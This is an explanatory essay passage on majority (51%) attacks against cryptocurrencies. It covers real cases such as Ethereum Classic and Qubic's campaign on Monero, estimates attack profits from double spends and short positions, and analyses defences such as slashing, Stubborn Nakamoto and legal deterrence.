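Double spending also paid far better than a short position could have. To earn $5.6 million from a 13% fall in the price, the attacker would have needed a short position of $43 million, or 5% of the value of all Ethereum Classic coins. In fact, the coins' total value fell by only about 2% before the next attack, so earning $5.6 million would have required a short position of about $240 million, more than a quarter of the value of all the coins.

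Bitcoin Gold's developers suspected that the 2018 attacker chose their currency because several large exchanges traded it in large amounts. A thief needs such exchanges to sell coins quickly, before anyone notices the fraud. A short seller needs them too, so the choice of target doesn't show whether the attacker planned to profit from theft or from short selling.

Some attackers may also have profited from pump-and-dump schemes, in which people buy a coin, push up its price with publicity or coordinated purchases, and sell to latecomers. *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks* (Shanaev, Shuraeva and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of such schemes before majority attacks. An attacker who ran one would gain outside the protocol without relying on coin lending or futures markets, which many small currencies lack. But the pattern doesn't prove that the people running the schemes were also the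 attackers.

### How far the price falls

Shanaev and colleagues used several versions of the event study method to measure how 14 attacks on 13 cryptocurrencies affected prices. An event study estimates how a price would have moved without the event, usually from how it had previously moved with the wider market, and attributes the difference between the actual and estimated movements to the event. They found that prices fell 12–15% immediately and had not returned to their earlier level a week later.

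The sample includes Bitcoin Gold, but most of the other currencies are obscure. The Block's *University researchers* lists Pigeoncoin, Krypton and Karbo among them, and doesn't list Ethereum Classic. The pump-and-dump schemes also make the result harder to interpret, because if somebody had inflated a coin's price just before an attack, part of the fall would have happened without the attack.

Ethereum Classic's price fell by similar or smaller amounts. In the January 2019 attack, Coinbase found double spends of 219,500 coins. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the price dropped around that time from a 24-hour high of $5.51 to a low of $4.93. That is a 10.5% fall, although comparing the highest price with the lowest exaggerates the effect. In August 2020, the total value of its coins fell by 12% between the day before the first attack and the day before the third. These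 figures don't adjust for movements in the rest of the market, and traders may have reacted less to the later attacks because they already knew the currency was vulnerable.

This evidence is consistent with Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's statement that there is only weak evidence of double spends crashing the price. A fall of 12–15% is large for a single day, but much smaller than the permanent 40% fall that would make mining equipment worthless in Budish's example. A permanent fall of 12–15% would destroy 30–38% of the equipment's value, so an outsider attacking Bitcoin would lose about $4–5 billion on equipment instead of $12.5 billion.

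A smaller fall also makes betting against the currency less profitable. The outsider in the earlier example had to spend $8.3 billion on an attack with a 95% chance of success. If success lowered bitcoin's price by 20%, the outsider would need a short position of $8.3 billion/(0.95 × 0.2), or about $44 billion, to break even on average. The position would have to be about $58 billion if the price fell by 15%, and about $73 billion if it fell by 12%.

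Bitcoin's price might not react as Pigeoncoin's did. People who own a tiny currency may already expect attacks, while a successful attack on Bitcoin would surprise almost everyone. In 2016, a thief exploited a programming error in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and took coins worth $50–60 million. Ether's price fell by about 30% within hours, even though Ethereum's consensus protocol had worked correctly. Known attacks are also biased towards larger price falls, because traders can't react to an attack that nobody notices. This bias matters less for predicting the profit of a short seller, who needs the attack to become public.

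### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Monero is a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, and people mine it on ordinary computer processors. In 2025, Qubic, a separate blockchain project, began directing its miners' computers to mine Monero. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reports that Qubic's share of Monero's hash power rose from less than 2% in May to more than 27%. Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, announced that the project would try to reach 51% in August.

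Qubic recruited miners by paying them more. According to figures from the risk analysis firm Chaos Labs, quoted in CryptoSlate's *Monero hit by critical 51% attack as Qubic gains control of network*, miners earned $3.13 a day with Qubic and $0.64 with ordinary Monero pools. A machine earns about the same number of Monero coins either way, so most of the difference presumably came from Qubic's own token, QUBIC. Qubic sold the Monero coins it mined and used part of the money to buy and destroy QUBIC tokens, hoping to raise the price of the rest.

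Qubic (2025) declared in a press release of 12 August that it had passed 51%, but Lee and Kim (2025) found a much smaller share in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the block data, observations of Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic published after each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed 50% in some hours, but it never reached 51% over a whole day.

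A miner without a majority can still reverse blocks if it is lucky. On 14 September, Qubic published a hidden branch that replaced 18 Monero blocks and invalidated 117 transactions. ForkLog quotes a podcaster who called it the largest reorganisation in Monero's history. Neither ForkLog nor Lee and Kim report that Qubic used the campaign to steal payments.

Lee and Kim found ten periods in which Qubic appeared to be mining selfishly. Its share of the hash power averaged 28.3% during these periods, and honest miners almost never built on its blocks in a tie. Under those conditions, selfish mining pays only for a miner with more than about a third of the hash power, so Qubic should have lost money. It did, getting only 25.8% of the blocks in the final chain. It clearly got more than its fair share of blocks in only two periods, both among the five in which it had more than a third of the hash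 power.

Qubic also made mistakes. In at least eleven cases, its miners built two rival blocks on the same earlier block, which wasted at least one of them. Over the whole campaign, Qubic lost 8.9% of its blocks, while everyone else lost 3.9%.

Monero adjusts its difficulty much faster than Bitcoin does, so Qubic could slow the chain down for a while and then mine honestly at the lower difficulty. Lee and Kim estimate that this earned Qubic about 462 extra blocks. Even with these, it got 11,045 blocks across the selfish periods and the intervals after them, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it would have got by mining honestly.

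Whether Qubic gained outside Monero depends on the dates chosen. According to the Chaos Labs figures, Monero's price fell 28% in the month before Qubic announced that it had a majority, while the QUBIC token rose 57%. But from 1 August to 17 October, Monero fell only 1% and QUBIC fell 43%. A trader who shorted Monero on 1 August could have gained about 20% by closing the position at the lowest daily price, but hardly anything by waiting until mid-October. These figures don't separate Qubic's effect from that of other news.

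Lee and Kim think Qubic may have had motives beyond mining revenue, including publicity, and they mention the Goldfinger attack as a possible comparison. But there is no evidence that Qubic bet against Monero. Ivancheglo argued publicly that Monero's price wouldn't fall after a majority attack, because people who valued anonymity had no alternative. He also announced the plan in advance, which gave traders time to lower their prices before any attack, whereas P, the attacker in Ford and Böhme's argument, would have kept it secret.

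Qubic's campaign against Monero therefore supports only part of the argument. Qubic had its own source of money, entered an open system, recruited a large share of the hash power, and disrupted the record even though this reduced its mining rewards. A model that counted only Monero's rewards would have predicted that a rational miner of Qubic's size would stay honest. But the campaign doesn't show that disrupting Monero was profitable overall.

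### Why Bitcoin and Ethereum have no known majority attack

Budish reports no majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum. With so many people watching these two blockchains, a long reorganisation would be very hard to miss, so the lack of known attacks on them probably means there haven't been any. On a small currency, an attack could have happened without anyone recording it. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *51% Attacks* explains that an attack can't be detected later unless somebody was watching at the time, and that exchanges have a reason to hide their losses, since customers might think they were insolvent. The Initiative's own monitoring system found more than 40 reorganisations of at least six blocks on smaller currencies in 2019 and 2020.

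Cost is the most obvious explanation. The attackers of Ethereum Classic and of Bitcoin Gold in 2020 rented hash power for a few hours and had no equipment to lose. Lovejoy (2020), in *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*, points out that Bitcoin's miners have invested heavily in their machines and are reluctant to rent out any significant fraction of the network's hash power. To attack Bitcoin, an outsider would have to spend billions of dollars on machines.

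Attackers can sometimes borrow voting power in systems where it comes from coins instead of machines. In April 2022, somebody used a very short loan to get a majority of the votes in Beanstalk Farms, then voted to transfer $182 million of its funds to themselves. Ethereum's validators must lock up deposits, which slashing can destroy, so an attacker couldn't take over its consensus with such a loan.

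But cost doesn't explain why existing miners haven't attacked. In mid-2014, the pool GHash.io briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's hash power, so its operator could have tried a double spend without buying any machines. Bitcoin's price fell from $633 to $600 on the news, and a prominent developer, Peter Todd, sold half of his bitcoins. No majority attack followed. The pool's members were already threatening to leave, and its operator was publicly known. Its owner, CEX.io, was also a cryptocurrency exchange, so a loss of confidence in Bitcoin would have hurt its main business.

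GHash.io may have held back out of honesty, fear of the law or concern for its future income, and a single case isn't enough to tell which. The case is also weak evidence about Ford and Böhme's attack, because in 2014 there was hardly any market in which the pool could have made a large bet against Bitcoin.

The explanation that miners protect their long-term holdings fits the contrast between large and small currencies. Bitcoin's miners own specialised machines that would lose value if the price fell, whereas the people who rented hash power to attack Ethereum Classic did not own such machines. But a short position undermines this explanation more directly than the others, because it lets a miner profit from a fall in the price.

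Fear of detection and punishment doesn't stop everyone, since attackers have robbed exchanges that could check their customers' identities. It may matter more on Bitcoin, because a company with a third of Bitcoin's machines can't hope to stay anonymous the way somebody who rents hash power for twelve hours can. Early detection can also make an attack fail, as it did for Bitcoin Gold in July 2020. That defence depended on a small group of developers persuading pools and exchanges to install new software within days, which would be harder to organise for Bitcoin.

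Honesty is the hardest explanation to test. Qubic's campaign suggests that many miners will follow the highest pay even when the pool's leader has openly announced a takeover. But The Block reports that Qubic temporarily fell from first to seventh place among Monero's pools after a backlash from Monero's community, so at least some miners may care about more than money. Bitcoin's miners could be more or less loyal than Monero's, and nobody has tested this by offering them five times their usual income.

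The absence of attacks is evidence against Ford and Böhme's claim that their argument "effectively guarantees" them, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a majority attack on Bitcoin had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 18 years would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. The relevant period is shorter for an attack financed by a short position, because options on the largest Bitcoin fund have existed for only about two years. Even if such an attack had a 50% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be 25%.

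## What protocol designers can do about it

Ford and Böhme give designers two options: identify the participants, so that the police can find an attacker, or secure the system against arbitrary behaviour. Designers can't remove the premise that outsiders have more money than the blockchain is worth, but identity checks remove the premise that anyone can join anonymously. Partial measures, such as confiscating attackers' deposits and restoring the record after an attack, remove none of the three premises, but they change the amounts in P's break-even condition. Confiscation makes an attack more expensive, and a quick recovery should make the price fall less. Rules such as inertial mining don't help against somebody who wants the currency to fail, because they only stop miners who want extra blocks.

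### How signatures identify the attackers

On Ethereum, a block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake have signed it. Suppose there are 90 validators with equal deposits, and attackers get two conflicting blocks finalised, one that pays an exchange and one that sends the same coins elsewhere. Each block has at least 60 signatures. That makes at least 120 signatures from 90 validators, so at least 30 of them signed both blocks. An honest validator never does this, so the signatures prove that at least a third of the validators broke the rules. The protocol can confiscate their deposits and leave the others alone.

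Bitcoin can't punish miners this way. A miner who works on a secret branch signs nothing contradictory, and the branch looks just like the work of honest miners who had lost contact with the network. The software also can't confiscate or disable the miner's chips.

Budish and colleagues point out that slashing works only if every honest validator receives the evidence before the attackers withdraw and sell their deposits. The honest validators must then agree on a new record without those deposits, while attackers strong enough to break the protocol try to stop them.

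### What counts as an expensive attack

Budish and colleagues call a protocol EAAC, short for "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", if it punishes attackers without hurting anyone else. The table shows three outcomes of an attack when attackers have invested $40 million in chips or deposits and honest participants $60 million.

| What happens after the attack | Attackers have left | Honest participants have left | Kind of attack |
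|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million | $60 million | Cheap |
| The coin's price halves | $20 million | $30 million | Expensive due to collapse |
| The protocol slashes a third of the total | $7 million | $60 million | Expensive in the absence of collapse |

The formal definition holds prices fixed and has two conditions. First, honest participants must always be able to recover everything they have invested. Second, after any attack that makes honest participants accept conflicting records, there must be a time at which the attackers can recover less than they have invested. The definition doesn't cover attacks that only halt the system, and any loss to the attackers, however small, satisfies the second condition.

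### When targeted punishment is possible

Whether a protocol can be EAAC depends on the network and on whether honest participants stay online. If these participants may go offline without warning, Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol that keeps adding transactions can be EAAC against attackers with half the resources, even if every message arrives on time.

To see why, suppose the participants form two groups, X and Y, with equal resources. X attacks by ignoring Y and running the protocol among its own members, as if everybody in Y had gone offline. The protocol has to keep working when people go offline, so X can confirm transactions alone. Y hears nothing from X and confirms transactions too, some of which conflict with X's. Later, X publishes everything it has done.

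Somebody who joins at this point sees two complete records, each made with half of the resources, and cannot tell from them which group was hiding. If the protocol takes money from X, it must also take money from X in the mirror-image case, in which X is honest and Y was hiding. It therefore either lets some attackers keep everything or punishes some honest participants.

This result rules out targeted punishment for Bitcoin and for proof-of-stake systems that use a longest-chain rule. A protocol can avoid this limit by requiring honest validators to stay online, because it can then refuse to confirm anything that only half the stake supports.

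But if there is no known limit on how long messages can take, no protocol can be EAAC against attackers with a third of the stake. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a third, and only Y is dishonest. A network failure cuts X off from Z. Y stays in touch with both and tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. X and Y together have two thirds of the stake, which is enough to confirm transactions, and so do Y and Z. Y has now signed two conflicting records, but nobody honest has seen both. By the time the connection returns, Y has withdrawn its deposits and sold them, which also protects it from any later fall in the price.

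Targeted punishment is possible if honest validators stay online and message delays have a known limit. For these conditions, Budish and colleagues designed a proof-of-stake protocol that is EAAC against attackers with less than two thirds of the stake. The delay limit can be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact each other by other means if the network fails. The protocol still confirms transactions at the network's normal speed when nobody is attacking.

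The design builds on Tendermint, a protocol in which validators vote on each block in two stages. It adds a third stage because, with only two, the evidence might not reach every honest validator in time. Withdrawing a deposit takes longer than the limit on message delays, so the attackers' coins are still locked when the evidence arrives.

The honest validators then have to agree on a new starting block. Suppose the attackers had 60% of the stake. Slashing removes at least 33 percentage points, which leaves them with 27 against the honest validators' 40. That is 40% of the remaining stake, enough to block any vote that needs two thirds. The protocol therefore switches to a slower procedure, published by Dolev and Strong in 1983, and then needs signatures from only a majority of the remaining stake. If the attackers had started with two thirds, they would still have half of the stake after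 slashing, and this approach would fail.

The attackers lose at least a third of all the stake, which is 83% of their deposits if they had 40% of the stake and 56% if they had 60%. No protocol can guarantee a larger penalty, because attackers need to misuse only a third of the stake and can behave honestly with the rest. The theorem applies to this protocol, not to Ethereum itself, but it supports Ethereum's use of long waits for withdrawals and penalties for going offline.

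### Validators who have already left

*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) proves that without an outside source of trust, no proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee that it can slash anyone. The proof relies on validators who attack after withdrawing their stake.

Suppose validators with more than two thirds of the stake withdraw their coins but keep their old signing keys. A year later, they use the keys to sign a different history, which branches off from a time when they were still validators and in which new validators they have chosen take over. A newcomer who sees both histories can prove from the signatures that the old validators cheated, but those validators have no deposits left to confiscate. The newcomer also can't tell which history's current validators are genuine, so slashing either group might punish honest people.

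The protocol of Budish and colleagues avoids this attack by assuming that attackers never have two thirds of the stake and that honest validators stay honest after leaving. Tas and colleagues assume that anybody who leaves may turn dishonest. This is the safer assumption if participants are rational, since a former validator has little to lose by selling an old key and P could buy many of them cheaply. Telling validators to delete their keys doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check that they have done it, as O'Connor observed about the same idea.

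In practice, newcomers get a recent checkpoint from people they trust. People take time to agree on a checkpoint, so validators have to wait to withdraw their stake. In 2022, Tas and colleagues put the wait at 13 days for Ethereum, 14 for Avalanche and 21 for blockchains in the Cosmos network. Their own design, Babylon, uses Bitcoin as a clock. Validators regularly post a signed hash of their chain to Bitcoin, and if two histories conflict, the one whose hash appeared there first counts. This cuts the wait to less than five hours and costs under $10,000 a year in Bitcoin fees. However, anyone who can rewrite Bitcoin's history can interfere with the clock.

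Even timely evidence doesn't guarantee a penalty, because a blockchain that the attack has stopped can't process the transaction that would confiscate the deposits. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) proposes that validators keep their deposits on Bitcoin instead and lose them automatically if the other blockchain's record splits. The deposits would also keep their value if the other blockchain's own coin became worthless.

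### Halting Ethereum

Validators with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can stop blocks from becoming final by staying silent. Silence isn't proof of misconduct, as conflicting signatures are, because the validators may have had a power cut. Ethereum therefore takes silent validators' deposits only slowly. Budish calculated what a halt would cost the attackers, as a share of the honest validators' total stake. He also considered a stricter version of Ethereum in which validators with 90% of the stake must sign each block.

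| Length of the halt | Two thirds must sign (current rule) | 90% must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 2 days | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| 1 week | 4.68% | 1.04% |
| 2 weeks | 20.53% | 4.56% |

Doubling the length of a halt roughly quadruples its cost, so short halts are cheap. The stricter rule would make them even cheaper, but it would also let a protocol like that of Budish and colleagues punish attackers who hold up to 90% of the stake for signing conflicting blocks, instead of up to two thirds. Designers have to choose whether they worry more about halts or about conflicting blocks.

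*Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows that validators can be punished for silence under a stronger assumption about the network. It describes a method for identifying which validators caused a halt and producing proof against them, so that the protocol can slash them. It also proves that no method can do this if the network is too unreliable or the attackers are too strong.

### Whether slashing answers Ford and Böhme

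The definition of EAAC assumes a fixed coin price, while P makes money from a change in the price. The theorems therefore don't establish whether P can profit, but a short calculation shows how much slashing helps.

Suppose P has deposited coins worth A dollars and has a short position of N dollars. An attack lowers the price by a fraction d, so the short position gains dN. Without slashing, P's deposit loses dA, and the attack is profitable if N > A. With slashing, P loses the whole deposit, so the attack is profitable only if

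N > A/d.

Suppose all deposits together are worth $90 billion, and P needs validators holding a third of them, or $30 billion, to sign conflicting blocks. Without slashing, P needs a short position of $30 billion however far the price falls. With slashing, P needs $150 billion if the attack lowers the price by 20%, and $60 billion if the price halves. If the coin becomes worthless, slashing makes no difference, and P still needs $30 billion, because the confiscated coins would have been worthless anyway. Slashing is therefore more effective against a thief whose attack barely affects the price than against a saboteur who destroys the currency.

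P's short position has no theoretical limit, while the penalty can't exceed P's deposit. Tas and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for new blockchains, whose coins may be worth little even if people use the blockchains for valuable transactions. For a large blockchain, the size of the market limits the position in practice. Budish puts the open interest in Ethereum futures on the major cryptocurrency exchanges at about $9.5 billion in April 2024, far less than $150 billion. Slashing probably makes it unprofitable to bet on conflicting blocks in a market of that size, but the market can grow.

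P would probably do better to halt the blockchain, since any visible failure will do. In this example, honest validators have deposits worth $60 billion, so a one-day halt costs P $54 million. If the halt lowers the price by 5% for a few days, P needs a short position of about $1.1 billion to break even, which is well within the size of that market. P still has to own or borrow $30 billion of coins to deposit, but they regain their value when the price recovers. If the fall is permanent, those coins also lose $1.5 billion, and the required short position rises to about $31 billion.

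Slashing also makes bribery more expensive, as Newman expected. According to Budish and colleagues, Deb and co-authors likewise conclude that bribes must be large if slashing works, because a validator who takes one loses its deposit.

### Users who restore the record

Users can also defend a blockchain by refusing to accept the attacker's version of the record. In 2016, after the theft from The DAO, Ethereum's users changed the record to return the stolen coins. Some people objected and kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic, whose users still reject such interventions. Leshno and colleagues observe that Ethereum Classic has since suffered several majority attacks and Ethereum none. This is weak evidence that the threat of intervention deters attackers, because Ethereum Classic was also much cheaper to attack.

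Leshno and colleagues don't rely on payments to miners to deter attacks, since a successful attacker receives them too. In their variant of Bitcoin, called Stubborn Nakamoto, the computers themselves refuse to accept a record that arrives suspiciously late. Stubborn Nakamoto has the same miners and puzzles as Bitcoin, but it requires a known limit on how long a message takes to reach everyone. Suppose the limit is one minute, an exchange waits for six blocks, and the block containing a payment to the exchange reaches that depth at noon. Each computer then follows three rules:

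- It waits until 12:02. If no conflicting block has also become six blocks deep by then, it makes the payment final and never reverses it.
- If it sees such a conflicting block by 12:04, it halts.
- After 12:04, it ignores any conflicting block and everything built on it.

Under these rules, no amount of hash power can make two honest computers finalise conflicting payments. Suppose the exchange's computer finalises the payment at 12:02. Every other honest computer must have received the payment's block, and the blocks on top of it, by 12:01. If one of them had accepted a conflicting block by then, the exchange's computer would have received that block by 12:02 and wouldn't have finalised the payment. If a conflicting block turns up later, the other computers already have the payment, so they either halt or ignore the new block. A double spender therefore can't reverse the payment by publishing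 a secret branch several hours later.

This works only if the exchange is online. An attacker who controls the exchange's internet connection can show it a false branch for the cost of mining six blocks, about $1.5 million at Bitcoin's average reward. Proof of stake may protect the exchange better, because the false branch would contain signatures that could cost the attackers their deposits once the exchange reconnects.

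### What the protocol asks of its users

If an attacker with a majority of the hash power halts Stubborn Nakamoto, users have to restart it by publishing a new starting block. Leshno and colleagues show that users can build this block from the record of any one honest computer, because all honest computers agree on every payment that any of them has finalised. But users must know of a computer they can trust, agree to use its record and tell everybody else.

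Leshno and colleagues prove that no permissionless protocol can both stay consistent and recover from every attack without help from outside the protocol. An attacker can always run a parallel copy of the system, and a newcomer can't tell from the messages alone which copy is genuine. They compare this with Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, which share the same early history. Someone joining one of them needs outside information to tell which is which, and choosing the chain with more hash power doesn't help a person who wants Bitcoin Cash.

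They argue that the users' role is small, since it matters only after an attack and leaves users little to decide. That is true if users only restart the system. But the DAO case shows that users who can agree on a new record can also undo transactions that followed the protocol's rules. People who hold coins on such a system therefore trust other users not to undo their valid transactions.

The claim that security doesn't depend on paying miners is true of the guarantee against conflicting payments. But if rewards fell and most miners left, it would become cheaper to gather a majority and halt the system.

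An attacker could still bet on a halt by shorting the coin, and causing the halt may be cheap. It requires a branch of at least six blocks, and the attacker loses the rewards for those blocks when users restart the system. Miners who already have a majority of the hash power would therefore give up about $1.5 million. If the halt briefly lowered the price by 5%, a short position of $30 million would cover that loss. A newcomer would first have to acquire a majority of the hash power, which would cost billions of dollars on Bitcoin.

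### Changing the hash function

If Bitcoin users changed the hash function after an attack, they would make the honest miners' chips useless along with the attacker's. Budish and colleagues therefore put this punishment in the same category as a collapse in Bitcoin's price.

The threat may deter a thief who owns chips. It deters a short seller less, because ruining every miner could lower the coin's price further and increase the profit from the bet. It doesn't deter somebody who has only rented hash power.

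Users of a proof-of-stake system can be more selective, since they can agree on a new record that leaves out only the attackers' coins. Budish notes that Ethereum's documentation relies on this option against attackers with two thirds of the stake, whom the protocol can't punish by itself. But then users have to decide who the attackers were.

### Identity and the law

A court's penalty doesn't have to stop at the value of a deposit. Budish points out that the law can take all of an attacker's assets and put the attacker in prison. It can also make the penalty grow with the gain. Suppose P gains G dollars from an attack and the police catch P with probability q. If they do, the court takes back the gain and adds a fine of the same size. P's expected profit, before the cost of the attack, is

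(1 − q)G − qG = (1 − 2q)G.

This is negative if q is more than a half, however large G is. If the fine is three times the gain, a 25% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the profit. So the law can deter even an attacker with a huge short position, as long as the court can collect the fine. It may not deter a hostile government, or someone in a country that won't cooperate.

How much openness a system loses depends on whom the law identifies. A closed system gives up open entry completely. A less drastic option is to identify only the validators and let anybody make payments, as in the regulated blockchains that Naderi and Gramoli have in mind. This removes the first premise as far as consensus is concerned, because P can't become a validator anonymously. But the authorities could then order the known validators to censor transactions. Identifying validators could also weaken what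 Leshno and colleagues see as the main benefit of permissionless systems, that free entry stops operators from charging monopoly prices. They note that payment companies collected $2.2 trillion in revenue worldwide in 2022. If validator licences are hard to get, the people who hold them may be able to charge more too.

Governments could instead require every exchange that offers short positions to identify its customers. The police could then look for whoever made a fortune on the day of an attack, and the blockchain would stay as open as before. Budish thinks that short sellers who attack a blockchain might face prison and large fines. But traders can now make large bets on exchanges that don't check identities.

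The law can also protect most users without protecting the blockchain itself. Budish describes systems that use the blockchain only for occasional large payments, with long waiting periods, while ordinary companies handle everyday payments. He asks what a permissionless system adds if it ultimately relies on the law. A designer can answer that anyone can still become an operator, but can then no longer claim that the system needs no courts.

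### How to state a security claim

The claim "secure against rational attackers" is too vague to be useful because it omits what the attackers might gain. Designers could avoid most of the confusion that Ford and Böhme complain about by specifying three more things.

Designers should say which payoffs they have counted. If a proof shows only that a miner can't increase its share of the blocks, they should claim only that, and not that the miner can't increase its profit. They should also say whether they assume the coin's price stays the same, and whether they have included double spends, bribes and bets.

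Protocol designers should state which coalitions their security claim covers. Even if no single miner has more than 50% of the hash power, miners acting together can exceed that limit. Designers should give the size of the largest coalition that can't gain by deviating together, measured in hash power or stake rather than number of members, because one person can use many identities. They should also state whether the claim allows for outsiders paying the members.

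Finally, they should state the largest outside gain that the system can tolerate, in dollars, for each kind of failure. For the proof-of-stake example above, an honest claim might be:

- Validators who finalise conflicting blocks lose at least $30 billion, provided that they have less than two thirds of the stake, honest validators stay online, messages arrive within two weeks and former validators don't misuse their old keys.
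- Validators with just over a third of the stake can halt the system for a day at a cost of $54 million.
- These figures leave out changes in the coin's price and any penalties imposed by courts or users.

A rational participant will look for the cheapest failure that moves the price. If the participant already has the stake needed and the price soon recovers, this system can tolerate an outside gain of $54 million, not $30 billion.

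Designers should also date the claim, because the possible gain changes with the market. Budish found about $160 million of open interest in Bitcoin futures when he wrote his first draft in June 2018. By April 2024, open interest was about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. A designer who had correctly shown in 2018 that nobody could win $1 billion by betting against Bitcoin would have had to redo the calculation in 2024, even if the protocol hadn't changed.
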